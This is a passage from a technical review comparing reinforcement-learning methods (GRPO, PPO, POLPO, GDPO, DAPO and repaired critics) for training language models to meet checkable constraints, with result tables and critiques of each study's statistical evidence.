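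Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also tried an anchor halfway between the group's mean and a perfect score. When all the responses in a group receive the same imperfect score, this anchor gives each of them a negative advantage. The policy drifted far from the reference model, its outputs became more random, and it earned less reward than under ordinary GRPO. This fits the earlier argument that pushing a model away from its failures hardly moves it towards compliant answers.

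### How much hard success improved

With groups of eight, the hard success rates on IFEval and on the 500-prompt test set were as follows.

| Training | Gemma, IFEval | Gemma, 500 prompts | Llama, IFEval | Llama, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 18.8% | 46.8% | 20.8% |
| GRPO | 62.4% | 29.0% | 58.5% | 24.8% |
| Mixed temperatures only | 63.7% | 29.6% | 59.1% | 24.6% |
| Anchor only | 64.7% | 32.6% | 62.5% | 24.9% |
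| Bounded advantages only | 65.8% | 30.6% | 61.3% | 23.6% |
| Anchor and bounded advantages | 64.3% | 33.4% | 60.4% | 25.4% |
| All three (MDP-GRPO) | 64.1% | 32.8% | 59.8% | 25.2% |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement. It raised Gemma's IFEval score by 17.3 points, and the full method added another 1.7. Doubling the group size also mattered more than the full method's changes to GRPO. With groups of four, GRPO reached 58.2% for Gemma and 55.0% for Llama on IFEval, about four points less than with groups of eight. However, the larger groups use twice as many responses.

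The full method beat GRPO in all twelve comparisons (two models, two group sizes and three tests, including FollowBench), by 0.2 to 4.2 points. That consistency suggests a small real gain, but the twelve comparisons come from only four pairs of training runs, and Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues report no repeated seeds. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the standard error of the difference between two scores on it is about three points.

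The paper's abstract reports a gain in strict constraint satisfaction of up to 5.0% for Llama, but the tables don't support this for hard success. The full method's largest gain over GRPO on Llama is 2.0 points, and the largest for any variant is 4.0, from the variant with only the anchor. The closest match is the *soft* success rate on IFEval with groups of eight, which rose from 66.1% to 71.3%.

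Hard success fell steeply as prompts had more constraints. The untrained model scored below 10% on prompts with four constraints. On prompts with five, GRPO reached about 12%, and the combination of anchor and bounded advantages reached about 20%. If roughly a hundred of the test prompts have five constraints, that difference has a standard error of about five percentage points.

The training curves give mixed evidence on stability. The anchor reduced the share of zero-variance groups, and since it doesn't change any reward, it must have changed what the policy writes. Doubling its weight increased the KL divergence from the reference model without raising the reward. Mixed temperatures could also increase the divergence. The main text describes the divergence under bounded advantages as controlled, but according to an appendix, it tends to be higher than under GRPO. A stronger KL penalty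 on responses with negative advantages substantially reduced this divergence at a similar reward and produced the fewest zero-variance groups.

### Ranking only the clear improvements

All these runs used the pass-rate reward, which ranks responses even when they meet different constraints. Yamashita and colleagues avoid this in partial-order likelihood policy optimization (POLPO), which learns only from pairs where one response passes every check the other passes and at least one more.

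In the earlier example, program A (first and second tests) dominates C (first only), and B (third only) is comparable with neither. At the start of training, the methods weight the programs like this:

| Program | GRPO, all-pass | GRPO, pass-rate | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 |

GRPO with the pass-rate reward discourages B as much as C, although B is the only program that passes the third test. (GDPO gives the same numbers here before it normalizes across the batch.)

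POLPO's weights come from a ranking model. Each response has a score

$$s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)},$$

which is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model. The model's probability of ranking A above C is $e^{s_A}/(e^{s_A} + e^{s_C})$, and training maximizes the logarithm of this probability. B's score drops out. With more responses, POLPO maximizes the probability that one ranking respects all the dominance pairs together. The push on A and C weakens as their scores move apart, whereas GRPO would give the same group the same advantages every time.

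The earlier toy task with multiples of 3 and 11, a version of the programming exercise FizzBuzz, shows why training with the pass-rate reward can get stuck. The policy fills in three branches of the program, and the branch for 33 is the hardest to find. A program that handles each divisor but lacks this branch still passes 59 of the 60 checks. A program that handles 33 and the other multiples of 3 but not those of 11 passes only 56, so it gets a lower pass-rate reward. After 153,600 programs, the policy trained with POLPO had a 99.28% chance of getting 33 right, compared with 0.03% for the policy trained with the pass-rate reward.

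Yamashita and colleagues allowed each method up to 512,000 programs to reach a 90% probability of complete success. On each of three versions of the task with different divisors, POLPO succeeded with all five random seeds after about 100,000 programs. Pass-rate GRPO succeeded with three, three and one of the five seeds on the three versions, and all-pass GRPO succeeded with none. The all-pass failure is unsurprising because an untrained policy writes a correct program only about once in 2.8 million attempts. With fewer divisors to choose from, the rate rose to once in 37,000, and all-pass GRPO succeeded with every seed.

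### All-pass and pass-rate rewards on text

Language models start with a much better chance of success than the FizzBuzz policy. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on IFM5, a collection of prompts with one to five checkable constraints, and separately on MulDimIF, which groups prompts into four levels of difficulty. Each run took 400 steps, and each step used 64 prompts with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives hard success rates on test prompts from the same collections, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

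| Training | IFM5 | IFM5, five constraints | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| GRPO, all-pass | 56.4% ± 0.8 | 19.8% ± 2.6 | 88.3% ± 0.2 |
| GRPO, pass-rate | 57.1% ± 1.7 | 20.5% ± 1.1 | 89.1% ± 1.0 |
| GDPO | 56.8% ± 0.3 | 20.7% ± 1.3 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| Pairwise learning from dominance | 61.0% ± 0.6 | 25.2% ± 3.0 | 89.0% ± 0.4 |
| POLPO | 61.3% ± 0.2 | 26.2% ± 3.5 | 90.1% ± 0.7 |

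The all-pass and pass-rate rewards gave nearly the same result on IFM5, although the pass-rate reward provided a signal in far more of the initial groups. About a quarter of the prompts have just one constraint, and for these the two rewards are identical. The model may learn most constraints from these prompts and then combine them on longer prompts with several constraints.

POLPO leads pass-rate GRPO by 4.2 points on IFM5, or about four standard errors. On MulDimIF it leads by one point, which is within the variation between seeds.

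It isn't clear why POLPO leads on IFM5. Incomparable responses can't explain much, because they were rare. In about four-fifths of the initial groups that contained a dominance pair, dominance ranked all the different results in a single order, which matches the order by pass rate. Modelling the whole ranking isn't essential either, because a simpler method that learns from each dominance pair separately did almost as well. The remaining explanation is the form of the update, but results on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, complicate it. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, pass-rate GRPO solved 42.5% of these problems. Using dominance in GRPO's update gave 40.5%, and using pass rates in POLPO's update gave 42.0%. Only dominance combined with POLPO's update did better than pass-rate GRPO, at 44.7%.

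The choice between the two rewards matters more when a prompt also has a task to solve. MathIF asks mathematics questions with one to three constraints on the answer, such as a length limit or a ban on commas. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on similar questions and tested it on 420 problems, both with and without a separate segment of reasoning before the answer. During training, a correct answer counted as one more check. These are the results:

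| Training | All constraints met | Answer correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | | |
| GRPO, all-pass | 55.7% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GRPO, pass-rate | 76.0% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| POLPO | 81.4% | 26.9% | 21.4% |
| *With reasoning* | | | |
| GRPO, all-pass | 41.9% | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| GRPO, pass-rate | 70.5% | 38.8% | 30.7% |
| POLPO | 78.1% | 40.2% | 33.8% |

Without reasoning, the pass-rate reward raised full constraint compliance by 20 points over the all-pass reward, but the share of usable answers didn't improve. The pass-rate reward gives credit for meeting constraints even when the answer is wrong, so a small model can earn it on every problem it can't solve, whereas the all-pass reward also requires a correct answer. With reasoning, the pass-rate reward did better on all three measures, and it provided a signal in 76% of initial groups, compared with only 26% for the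 all-pass reward. These are single runs, and the standard error of a difference in the last column is about three points, so only the gap with reasoning between the all-pass reward and the other two is large relative to the error.

### Why GDPO's advantage comes and goes

GDPO did no better than GRPO on IFM5 or MulDimIF, but Liu and colleagues, who developed it, found consistent gains. Their tool-calling experiment used a reward of 0 or 1 for the output format and another from −3 to 3 for the function call. Their length experiment rewarded correct mathematical answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens.

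| Experiment | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 1.5B model | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calls, 3B model | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME problems, 1.5B model | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME problems, 7B model | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| IFM5 | All constraints met | 57.1% | 56.8% |
| MathIF with reasoning | Correct, all constraints met | 30.7% | 23.3% |
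| MBPP, 0.6B model | All tests passed | 42.5% | 36.5% |

The last three rows come from Yamashita and colleagues and use the pass-rate reward for GRPO. The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. In the length experiment, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though its accuracy was slightly lower in four of them.

Differences in reward range probably explain part of the disagreement. A function-call reward with a range of six points can outweigh a format reward with a range of one when GRPO adds them, while GDPO puts them on the same scale. Constraints on IFM5 already count equally, each as 0 or 1, so GDPO has less to correct. The caregiver study is consistent with this explanation, since its rewards also had different ranges and GDPO led to fewer violations than GRPO.

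The implementation may explain GDPO's poor result on MBPP. Yamashita and colleagues normalized its advantages across all tokens in a batch, so long responses had more influence on the average. In their tests, REINFORCE++, another method without a critic, used the same normalization. It also trailed GRPO on the 0.6B model, scoring 38.5% with the pass-rate reward. The two teams also measure success differently. Liu and colleagues report each requirement separately, and a model can improve on both requirements without meeting both in the same response more often.

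Their tool-calling experiment also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was about the same as with the division, but the share of outputs in the correct format was 0%, compared with 4.7% before training. Without the division, a group whose outputs differ only in format produces a small update, and groups with large differences in the function call outweigh it. The division inflates small reward differences, which may be why GRPO could learn a hard constraint at all in this experiment, even though the inflation looks like a mathematical flaw.

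In the length experiment, halving the weight on length barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer who wants shorter reasoning on average might accept that trade, but it is a poor one if the limit is a hard constraint.

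### Paying more for rarely met constraints

GDPO favours rarely met constraints as a side effect of its normalization. Zhang and colleagues do so deliberately. If $n_k$ of the $G$ responses in a group meet constraint $k$, and $n_{kl}$ meet both $k$ and $l$, their scarcity-aware reward for response $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} c_k(y_i)\left(1 - \frac{n_k}{G}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{|P_i|}\sum_{(k,l)\in P_i}\left(1 - \frac{n_{kl}}{\min(n_k, n_l)}\right),$$

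where $P_i$ is the set of constraint pairs that the response meets and $\alpha = 2$. In a group of 16, a constraint that two responses meet is worth 14 times as much in the first sum as one that 15 meet. The second sum pays for combining constraints that the model can meet separately but rarely together.

Before running GRPO on prompts with three to five constraints, Zhang and colleagues train the model on 900 successful examples of the constraint types that it met less than half the time, a step they call bootstrapping. The table gives strict accuracy on IFBench, a benchmark of constraint types that the training data doesn't contain.

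| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 27.7% |
| GRPO, one point per constraint met | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Bootstrapping, then the same GRPO | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| Bootstrapping, then GRPO with scarcity-aware rewards | 44.3% | 48.4% |

The new reward thus accounts for about five points of the nine-point gain, and bootstrapping for the other four. IFBench has only about 300 prompts, so each of these gains is close to its standard error, but both models show the same pattern. On IFEval, the new reward added only 0.7 and 1.7 points for the two models after bootstrapping.

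The formula can reward a violation more than full compliance, because its second sum is averaged over only the pairs a response meets. For example, with three constraints, A, B and C, a group of 16 might contain one response that meets all three, one that meets only A and B, six that meet only A and C, six that meet only B and C, and two that meet only C. The fully compliant response earns 1.02, while the one that meets only A and B earns 1.83 because its average contains only that rare pair. The all-pass and pass-rate rewards never rank a violation above full compliance. The good results suggest that such groups are uncommon, but a developer could prevent this misranking by dividing by the number of all pairs instead of the pairs met.

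A model's ability before GRPO can matter more than the reward. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO, with a reward based on the pass rate, to constraints that the model has to infer from the prompt. On the paper's own test set, GRPO alone raised the hard success rate of Qwen3-4B from 17.7% to 28.1%. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised it to 36.5%, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO raised it to 49.1%. Two extra reward terms, one for sound reasoning and one for outscoring a stronger model, contributed less than one point of the 49.1%, although they added 2.5 points with a 32B model.

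### Rewriting prompts to reuse failures

*Replay Failures as Successes* introduces another approach, hindsight instruction replay (HiR), which keeps the strict all-pass reward but changes the prompts. The policy writes six responses to a prompt, and the algorithm picks two that failed. For each, it creates a new prompt without the constraints the response broke and gives the response a reward of 1 under that prompt. The original prompt-response pair stays in the batch with a reward of 0.

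A lamp description that contains "cheap" becomes a success for a prompt that doesn't ban the word and remains a failure for the prompt that does. Only the ban differs between the two cases, so the model can learn which instruction it ignored.

HiR's formula weakens this lesson because it divides a token's probability under the new prompt by its old probability under the *original* prompt. If the model responds to the ban at all, "cheap" will be much more likely without it, so the ratio may start above PPO's clipping limit. If it does, that word in the replayed example contributes no gradient, and the contrast has to come from the original pair and the remaining tokens.

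HiR chooses which failures to replay by adding a measure of the model's uncertainty to the fraction of constraints met, multiplied by a weight. The weight starts at 2 and grows by 5% per step, reaching about 23 after 50 steps, so training shifts from favouring varied failures to favouring near misses. The experiments used 16,000 prompts with more than five constraints each and three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. *Replay Failures as Successes* reports better results than competing methods with less computation. But HiR updates the model with a version of REINFORCE++, so comparing it with GRPO does not isolate the effect of replay.

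### Discarding groups without a signal

*DAPO* (2025) leaves out zero-variance groups. Its dynamic sampling generates responses to more prompts than the batch needs, drops every prompt on which all responses succeed or all fail, and continues until the batch is full. GRPO would learn nothing from the dropped groups, but keeping them would take up places in the batch and make the update smaller and noisier. In *DAPO*'s experiments, training reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling, and according to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), this change contributed most to the improvement over GRPO.

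Those experiments concerned mathematics, but the initial groups on IFM5 suggest how much extra generation text constraints would require. With 17.7% of groups usable under the all-pass reward, filling a batch of 64 prompts would take about 360 prompts, or nearly 5,800 responses instead of 1,024. Under the pass-rate reward, it would take about 134 prompts. *DAPO* argues that the extra generation needn't slow training much, because the longest responses often determine how long a batch takes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends the technique but notes that responses must still be generated for the discarded prompts. Claims of better sample efficiency therefore depend on whether they count all generated responses or only those used in updates.

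Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts the model learns from. With groups of 16, a prompt with a 30% success rate almost always passes the filter, but one with a 1% success rate passes only 15% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) warns that this biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty, and gives hard prompts more responses instead. That can take a lot of compute, since at a 1% success rate the model needs to generate about 230 responses for a 90% chance of even one success.

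Other methods try to reduce wasted generation. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate before generating responses and keeps only prompts with intermediate predicted rates. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages, stops once a correct response appears, and reuses an earlier correct response to the same prompt if every new one fails.

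*Learning from Hard Prompts* increases the advantages of rare correct responses on hard prompts. This would also amplify a verifier's mistakes, which GRPO already magnifies when a single response is scored differently from the rest.

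## General studies of training stability and sample efficiency

Most of the experiments on constraints ran each algorithm once, at a single batch size. Researchers working on mathematics, coding and software agents have varied the batch size, repeated runs and examined how the critic fails. Their tasks rarely involve constraints like those in the lamp prompt but often use the same kind of pass-or-fail reward.

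### What efficiency and instability mean

Sample efficiency is the reward a method gains per unit of resource, which can be measured in sampled responses, distinct prompts, policy updates or GPU-hours. Suppose each batch has 512 responses, with PPO sampling one for each of 512 prompts and GRPO sampling eight for each of 64 prompts. If both reach the same hard success rate after 100 updates, with one update per batch and no prompt reused, each has used 51,200 responses, but PPO has used 51,200 distinct prompts and GRPO 6,400.

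| | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | 100 | 100 |
| Sampled responses | 51,200 | 51,200 |
| Distinct prompts | 51,200 | 6,400 |
| Networks trained | Policy and critic | Policy |

The two methods use the same number of updates and responses, but GRPO needs one-eighth as many distinct prompts and fewer GPU-hours. If PPO had needed only 60 updates, it would have used fewer updates and responses than GRPO but still more prompts. The shop can produce thousands of prompts by varying the product and the word limit, so it cares more about responses and GPU-hours, but a developer who needs experts to write prompts might care more about the number of prompts.

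When training is unstable, the reward may collapse, rising and then falling without recovering. Runs that differ only in their random seed may end with very different results. The KL divergence from the reference model may keep growing after the reward has stopped improving. The policy may also lose entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens. A policy with almost no entropy produces nearly the same output for a prompt every time, so the rewards within each group have zero variance and the policy stops exploring new outputs.

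Growing KL divergence and falling entropy are only warning signs of instability. A policy must move away from the reference model to learn anything, and one that has learned to end its output with "Order today." should be less random at that point. Collapse and variation between seeds are more direct evidence of instability.

### How batch size changes the comparison

The broadest comparison so far, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026), covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same number of responses per policy update, but PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO usually sampled 16. Both used the same policy objective, which ignores tokens whose probability ratio is outside 0.5 to 5, so the methods differed only in their advantage estimates.

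They also varied how much PPO relies on its critic. For a response of $H$ tokens, they set

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

The final reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, regardless of length, and the critic's later predictions carry the remaining weight. The final reward's weight is almost zero for $\alpha = 0.1$, 14% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 51% for $\alpha = 1.5$.

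Their explanation for the role of batch size concerns the direction of the update. Averaged over endless batches, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation points exactly along the true policy gradient. PPO with $\lambda < 1$ points slightly off it because the critic makes errors, but its updates usually vary less from batch to batch. Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true gradient, and $\nu$ the variance of its updates relative to the squared length of the average. A batch of $B$ responses then has an expected cosine of about

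$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

With invented values, the formula gives these results:

| Batch size | PPO ($a = 0.8$, $\nu = 100$) | GRPO ($a = 1$, $\nu = 400$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

A larger batch averages out the noise but not the critic's error, so GRPO overtakes PPO at a batch size of 433. Relying less on the critic brings $a$ closer to 1, which moves the crossover to larger batches or removes it.

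Wei and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pole (Pendulum) and making a two-legged figure run (HalfCheetah), using five seeds for each and giving the reward only at the end of an episode. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with three seeds and Qwen3.5-4B on terminal tasks with one seed. In a terminal task, the model can run commands for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens before hidden tests check the result. The table shows the batch size at which GRPO began to lead or PPO stopped leading.

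| Task | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
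| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

Longer episodes delayed GRPO in most cases, which fits the theory. When one reward between 0 and 1 covers a whole episode, the variance of the basic gradient estimate can grow in proportion to the number of actions. When episode length increased from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's measured $\nu$ rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah.

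The language-model scores, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks, were as follows.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
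| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the standard errors are at most 0.4 points at batch sizes of 16 or more, so PPO's lead at 16 and its deficit with $\alpha = 0.1$ at 1,024 are both clear. The terminal results are less certain because repeated tests of a single trained model don't measure variation between training runs. Wei and colleagues picked each mathematics run's best checkpoint, which would hide a late collapse, so the mathematics scores are better evidence about efficiency than about stability.

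### Whether PPO needs fewer samples

In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and batches of 128 scored 33.8, slightly more than GRPO with batches of 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO used 91 GPU-hours and GRPO used 342. With batches of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computation.

These estimates exclude the critic's earlier training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and 16,000 responses. With it included, PPO's total is about 141 GPU-hours and 41,600 responses, still well below GRPO's 342 GPU-hours and 102,400 responses. In mathematics, the critic's earlier training used 3,200 responses, as many as an entire run with batches of four. Even so, PPO reached 43.0 with 6,400 responses in total, while GRPO used 12,800 to reach 43.3.

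PPO also saw far more prompts per update. In a batch of 128 attempts at terminal tasks, PPO covered 128 different tasks and GRPO covered eight. This difference probably isn't the main reason for PPO's lead, at least in mathematics, where Wei and colleagues found that no other group size would have improved the cosine of GRPO's update by more than 0.02. They also gave the critic information that the policy couldn't see, such as reference solutions. Withholding it changed the mathematics average by at most 0.3 points for $\alpha = 1.5$.

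### Two faults in training the critic

PPO's efficiency gains matter little if training collapses. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, September 2026) traces many of PPO's collapses to how developers train the critic.

Training can go wrong when responses hit the length limit before they finish. Developers often exclude these responses from policy updates, because good reasoning that runs out of space earns the same low reward as bad reasoning. If they also exclude them from the critic's training, the policy loses its incentive to finish. Suppose half the responses hit the limit and score 0, while 80% of the finished ones pass and score 1. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.8, so passes get an advantage of 0.2 and failures get −0.8. These average zero over the finished responses, so the update doesn't make finishing more likely. A critic trained on all responses predicts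 0.4, so the advantages become 0.6 and −0.4. These average +0.4 over the finished responses, so the update favours finishing.

This happened when Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended coding problems. With both exclusions, the reward among finished responses improved while the share of unfinished responses approached 100%. Excluding unfinished responses only from the policy update worked better, but training still wasn't fully stable.

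The other fault comes from noisy rewards. For a given prompt, the expected squared size of the critic's gradient is proportional to

$$(\text{prediction} - \text{average reward})^2 + \text{variance of the reward}.$$

As the critic's predictions improve, reward variance dominates its loss, so the prompts with the most variable rewards have the most influence on its updates. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits each batch into four smaller critic updates, so that when an outlier triggers gradient clipping, the clipping shrinks the update from only a quarter of the batch.

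Zhou and colleagues compared this with ordinary PPO and three variants. VAPO changes how the critic learns and adapts $\lambda$ to response length, while the critic in HL-Gauss PPO predicts probabilities for a range of reward values. These are the best validation scores on coding (FrontierCS), mathematics (AIME24) and multi-turn search (Search-R1):

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME24 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
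| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, unfinished responses excluded from policy updates | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The margins are modest and come from single runs, but best scores don't show whether training later collapsed. EasyPPO did not collapse on any task, while every other method collapsed on at least one. In three runs of each method on FrontierCS, EasyPPO never collapsed and PPO with only the exclusion rule collapsed twice. This is encouraging, but three runs are too few to estimate how often either method fails.

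EasyPPO includes no comparison with GRPO, so its results can't show whether a repaired critic is better than none. It also needs 16 or 32 responses per prompt to estimate each standard deviation, while standard PPO can work with one. GRPO could compute its baseline from the same groups without training a critic.

### A critic that works with one response per prompt

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) compare a repaired critic with a group baseline in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They began with 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100% on them. Ordinary PPO improved and then collapsed.

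The first fix changed PPO's clipping. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops reinforcing a rare token once its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0012, but a common token can rise from 0.80 to 0.96 before the clip applies. Limiting the absolute change in probability instead of the ratio prevented the collapse at $\lambda = 1$. Training became unstable again at $\lambda = 0.99$, where the critic's errors enter the advantages. The critic was predicting rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and restricting its predictions to that range let the training reward approach 1.

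Qi and colleagues also trained the critic on the final reward alone, instead of on targets computed partly from its own earlier predictions. They stopped normalizing advantages across the batch as well. As the policy nears perfect performance, its advantages should shrink towards zero, but normalization scales them up and turns leftover noise into large updates.

In the wider tests, the group method was GRPO without division by the standard deviation, with 16 responses per prompt. Both methods used the new clipping and the same total number of responses. PPO with the repaired critic did better than the group method with the 1.5B model and one of two 30B models, and about as well with the other. On open-ended prompts that a language model scored against a rubric, PPO learned faster, but the group method eventually caught up. These results support PPO's efficiency per response, but they are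 weaker evidence about efficiency per GPU-hour, because Qi and colleagues don't count the critic's extra computation.

### GRPO's reputation for stability

*LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of training methods for reasoning, repeats the common claim that removing the critic saves memory and stabilizes learning. Removing it does save memory, but the stability claim fits the repaired versions of PPO much less well than it fits ordinary PPO, which collapsed. The first repair by Qi and colleagues was to a clipping rule that GRPO also uses, so removing the critic wouldn't fix that weakness.

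In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts but began to learn when the set grew to 1,000. With 30 prompts, a run of 300 steps would revisit each one about 80 times. The paper suggests that most prompts soon produced identical rewards within a group, leaving a few to dominate the updates. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't record how many groups had zero variance. GRPO's apparent efficiency per distinct prompt may therefore disappear when there are very few prompts.

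PPO might do better with a noisy learned reward if its critic averages out some of the errors. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason using rewards from another model that scored individual reasoning steps. PPO led in six of eight combinations of training and test data. Its average lead was 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The standard error of a difference between two models on GSM8K is about two points, so these results are effectively a tie.

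The paper also contradicts itself about this comparison. One appendix attributes PPO's small lead to its critic, but another concludes that GRPO was more stable and more accurate. The second appendix also calculates PPO's advantages from the mean and standard deviation of sampled outputs, without a critic. If the experiment did the same, it compared two kinds of group baseline.

### How large GRPO's groups need to be

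Another common claim is that GRPO needs groups of 64 or more. The number may come from DeepSeekMath, which used groups of 64 to train its 7B model, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes a mathematical case for large groups on hard prompts. It shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the size of GRPO's update on a prompt depends on the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Small groups underestimate this standard deviation on average. If the policy succeeds half the time, a group needs about 10 responses to reach 95% of the update that a very large group would give, compared with about 70 if the policy succeeds 5% of the time.

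But this calculation considers one prompt at a time. With a fixed budget of 512 responses and a 5% success rate, a developer can expect about 26 successes however the responses are grouped. Nearly every group of 64 contains a success, compared with only a third of groups of eight, but that third contains practically all the successes. GRPO discards only the groups of pure failures, which provide little training signal. The drawback of small groups is that a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.6, compared with roughly 4.4 for a success in a typical group of 64.

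Experiments don't support 64 as a minimum either. Wei and colleagues found that with batches of 4,096, groups of 16 were close to the best size in every setting they checked. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, *It Takes Two* found that groups of two can match groups of 16. The guide adds that pairs work best at success rates of 30–70%, because below 10% both responses often fail.

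Other results show that very small groups hurt training. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a 4B model learned faster on GSM8K with larger groups, up to eight. *EBPO* (2026) tested GRPO on Qwen3-8B with groups of 8, 16 and 32 and found that performance dropped markedly at eight. At that size, a variant that also uses results from related prompts outperformed GRPO by 11% on average. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) attributes GRPO's gains from larger groups mainly to fewer groups lacking a training signal. Larger groups also mean more responses if the number of prompts stays the same, as in the constraint experiments where groups of eight beat groups of four by about four points on IFEval.

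In classical control tasks, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that groups of eight episodes generally outperformed larger groups of up to 128. But its groups combined potentially unrelated episodes, so the result may not apply to groups of responses to the same prompt.

The best group size depends on the success rate, which differs between prompts and changes during training. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the problem with groups of eight, which can produce no correct answer to a hard question and more responses than necessary to an easy one. For lamp descriptions that the policy gets right about half the time, eight to 16 responses should be enough. If it succeeds 5% of the time, larger groups help, but easier prompts or a pass-rate reward may need less compute.

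### What applies to short outputs with hard constraints

A lamp description has perhaps 40 tokens, compared with up to 4,096 in the mathematics runs and 65,536 in the terminal tasks. Shorter outputs should reduce noise, so GRPO should match PPO at smaller batch sizes than it did in mathematics. This is an extrapolation, because only the control tasks varied length while holding the rest of the task fixed. This prediction also doesn't apply to a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before writing 20 words.

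A critic is also harder to justify when responses are quick to check. PPO needs fewer responses, but this saves less compute when a word counter takes almost no compute to run and a short description takes little time to generate. PPO still has to train and store the critic, which accounted for most of the extra memory in the JSON study. Needing fewer responses saves more compute if a language model judges each one, or if each one is a long tool-using session.

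The noise problem behind EasyPPO should be milder with discrete rewards. Among groups of 16 that contain both passes and failures, the standard deviation varies by a factor of about two at most, while the spread of graded coding scores can vary much more between prompts. Restricting the critic's predictions to the possible rewards is just as easy for constraints. Giving the critic extra information probably helps less, because the prompt already lists the constraints.

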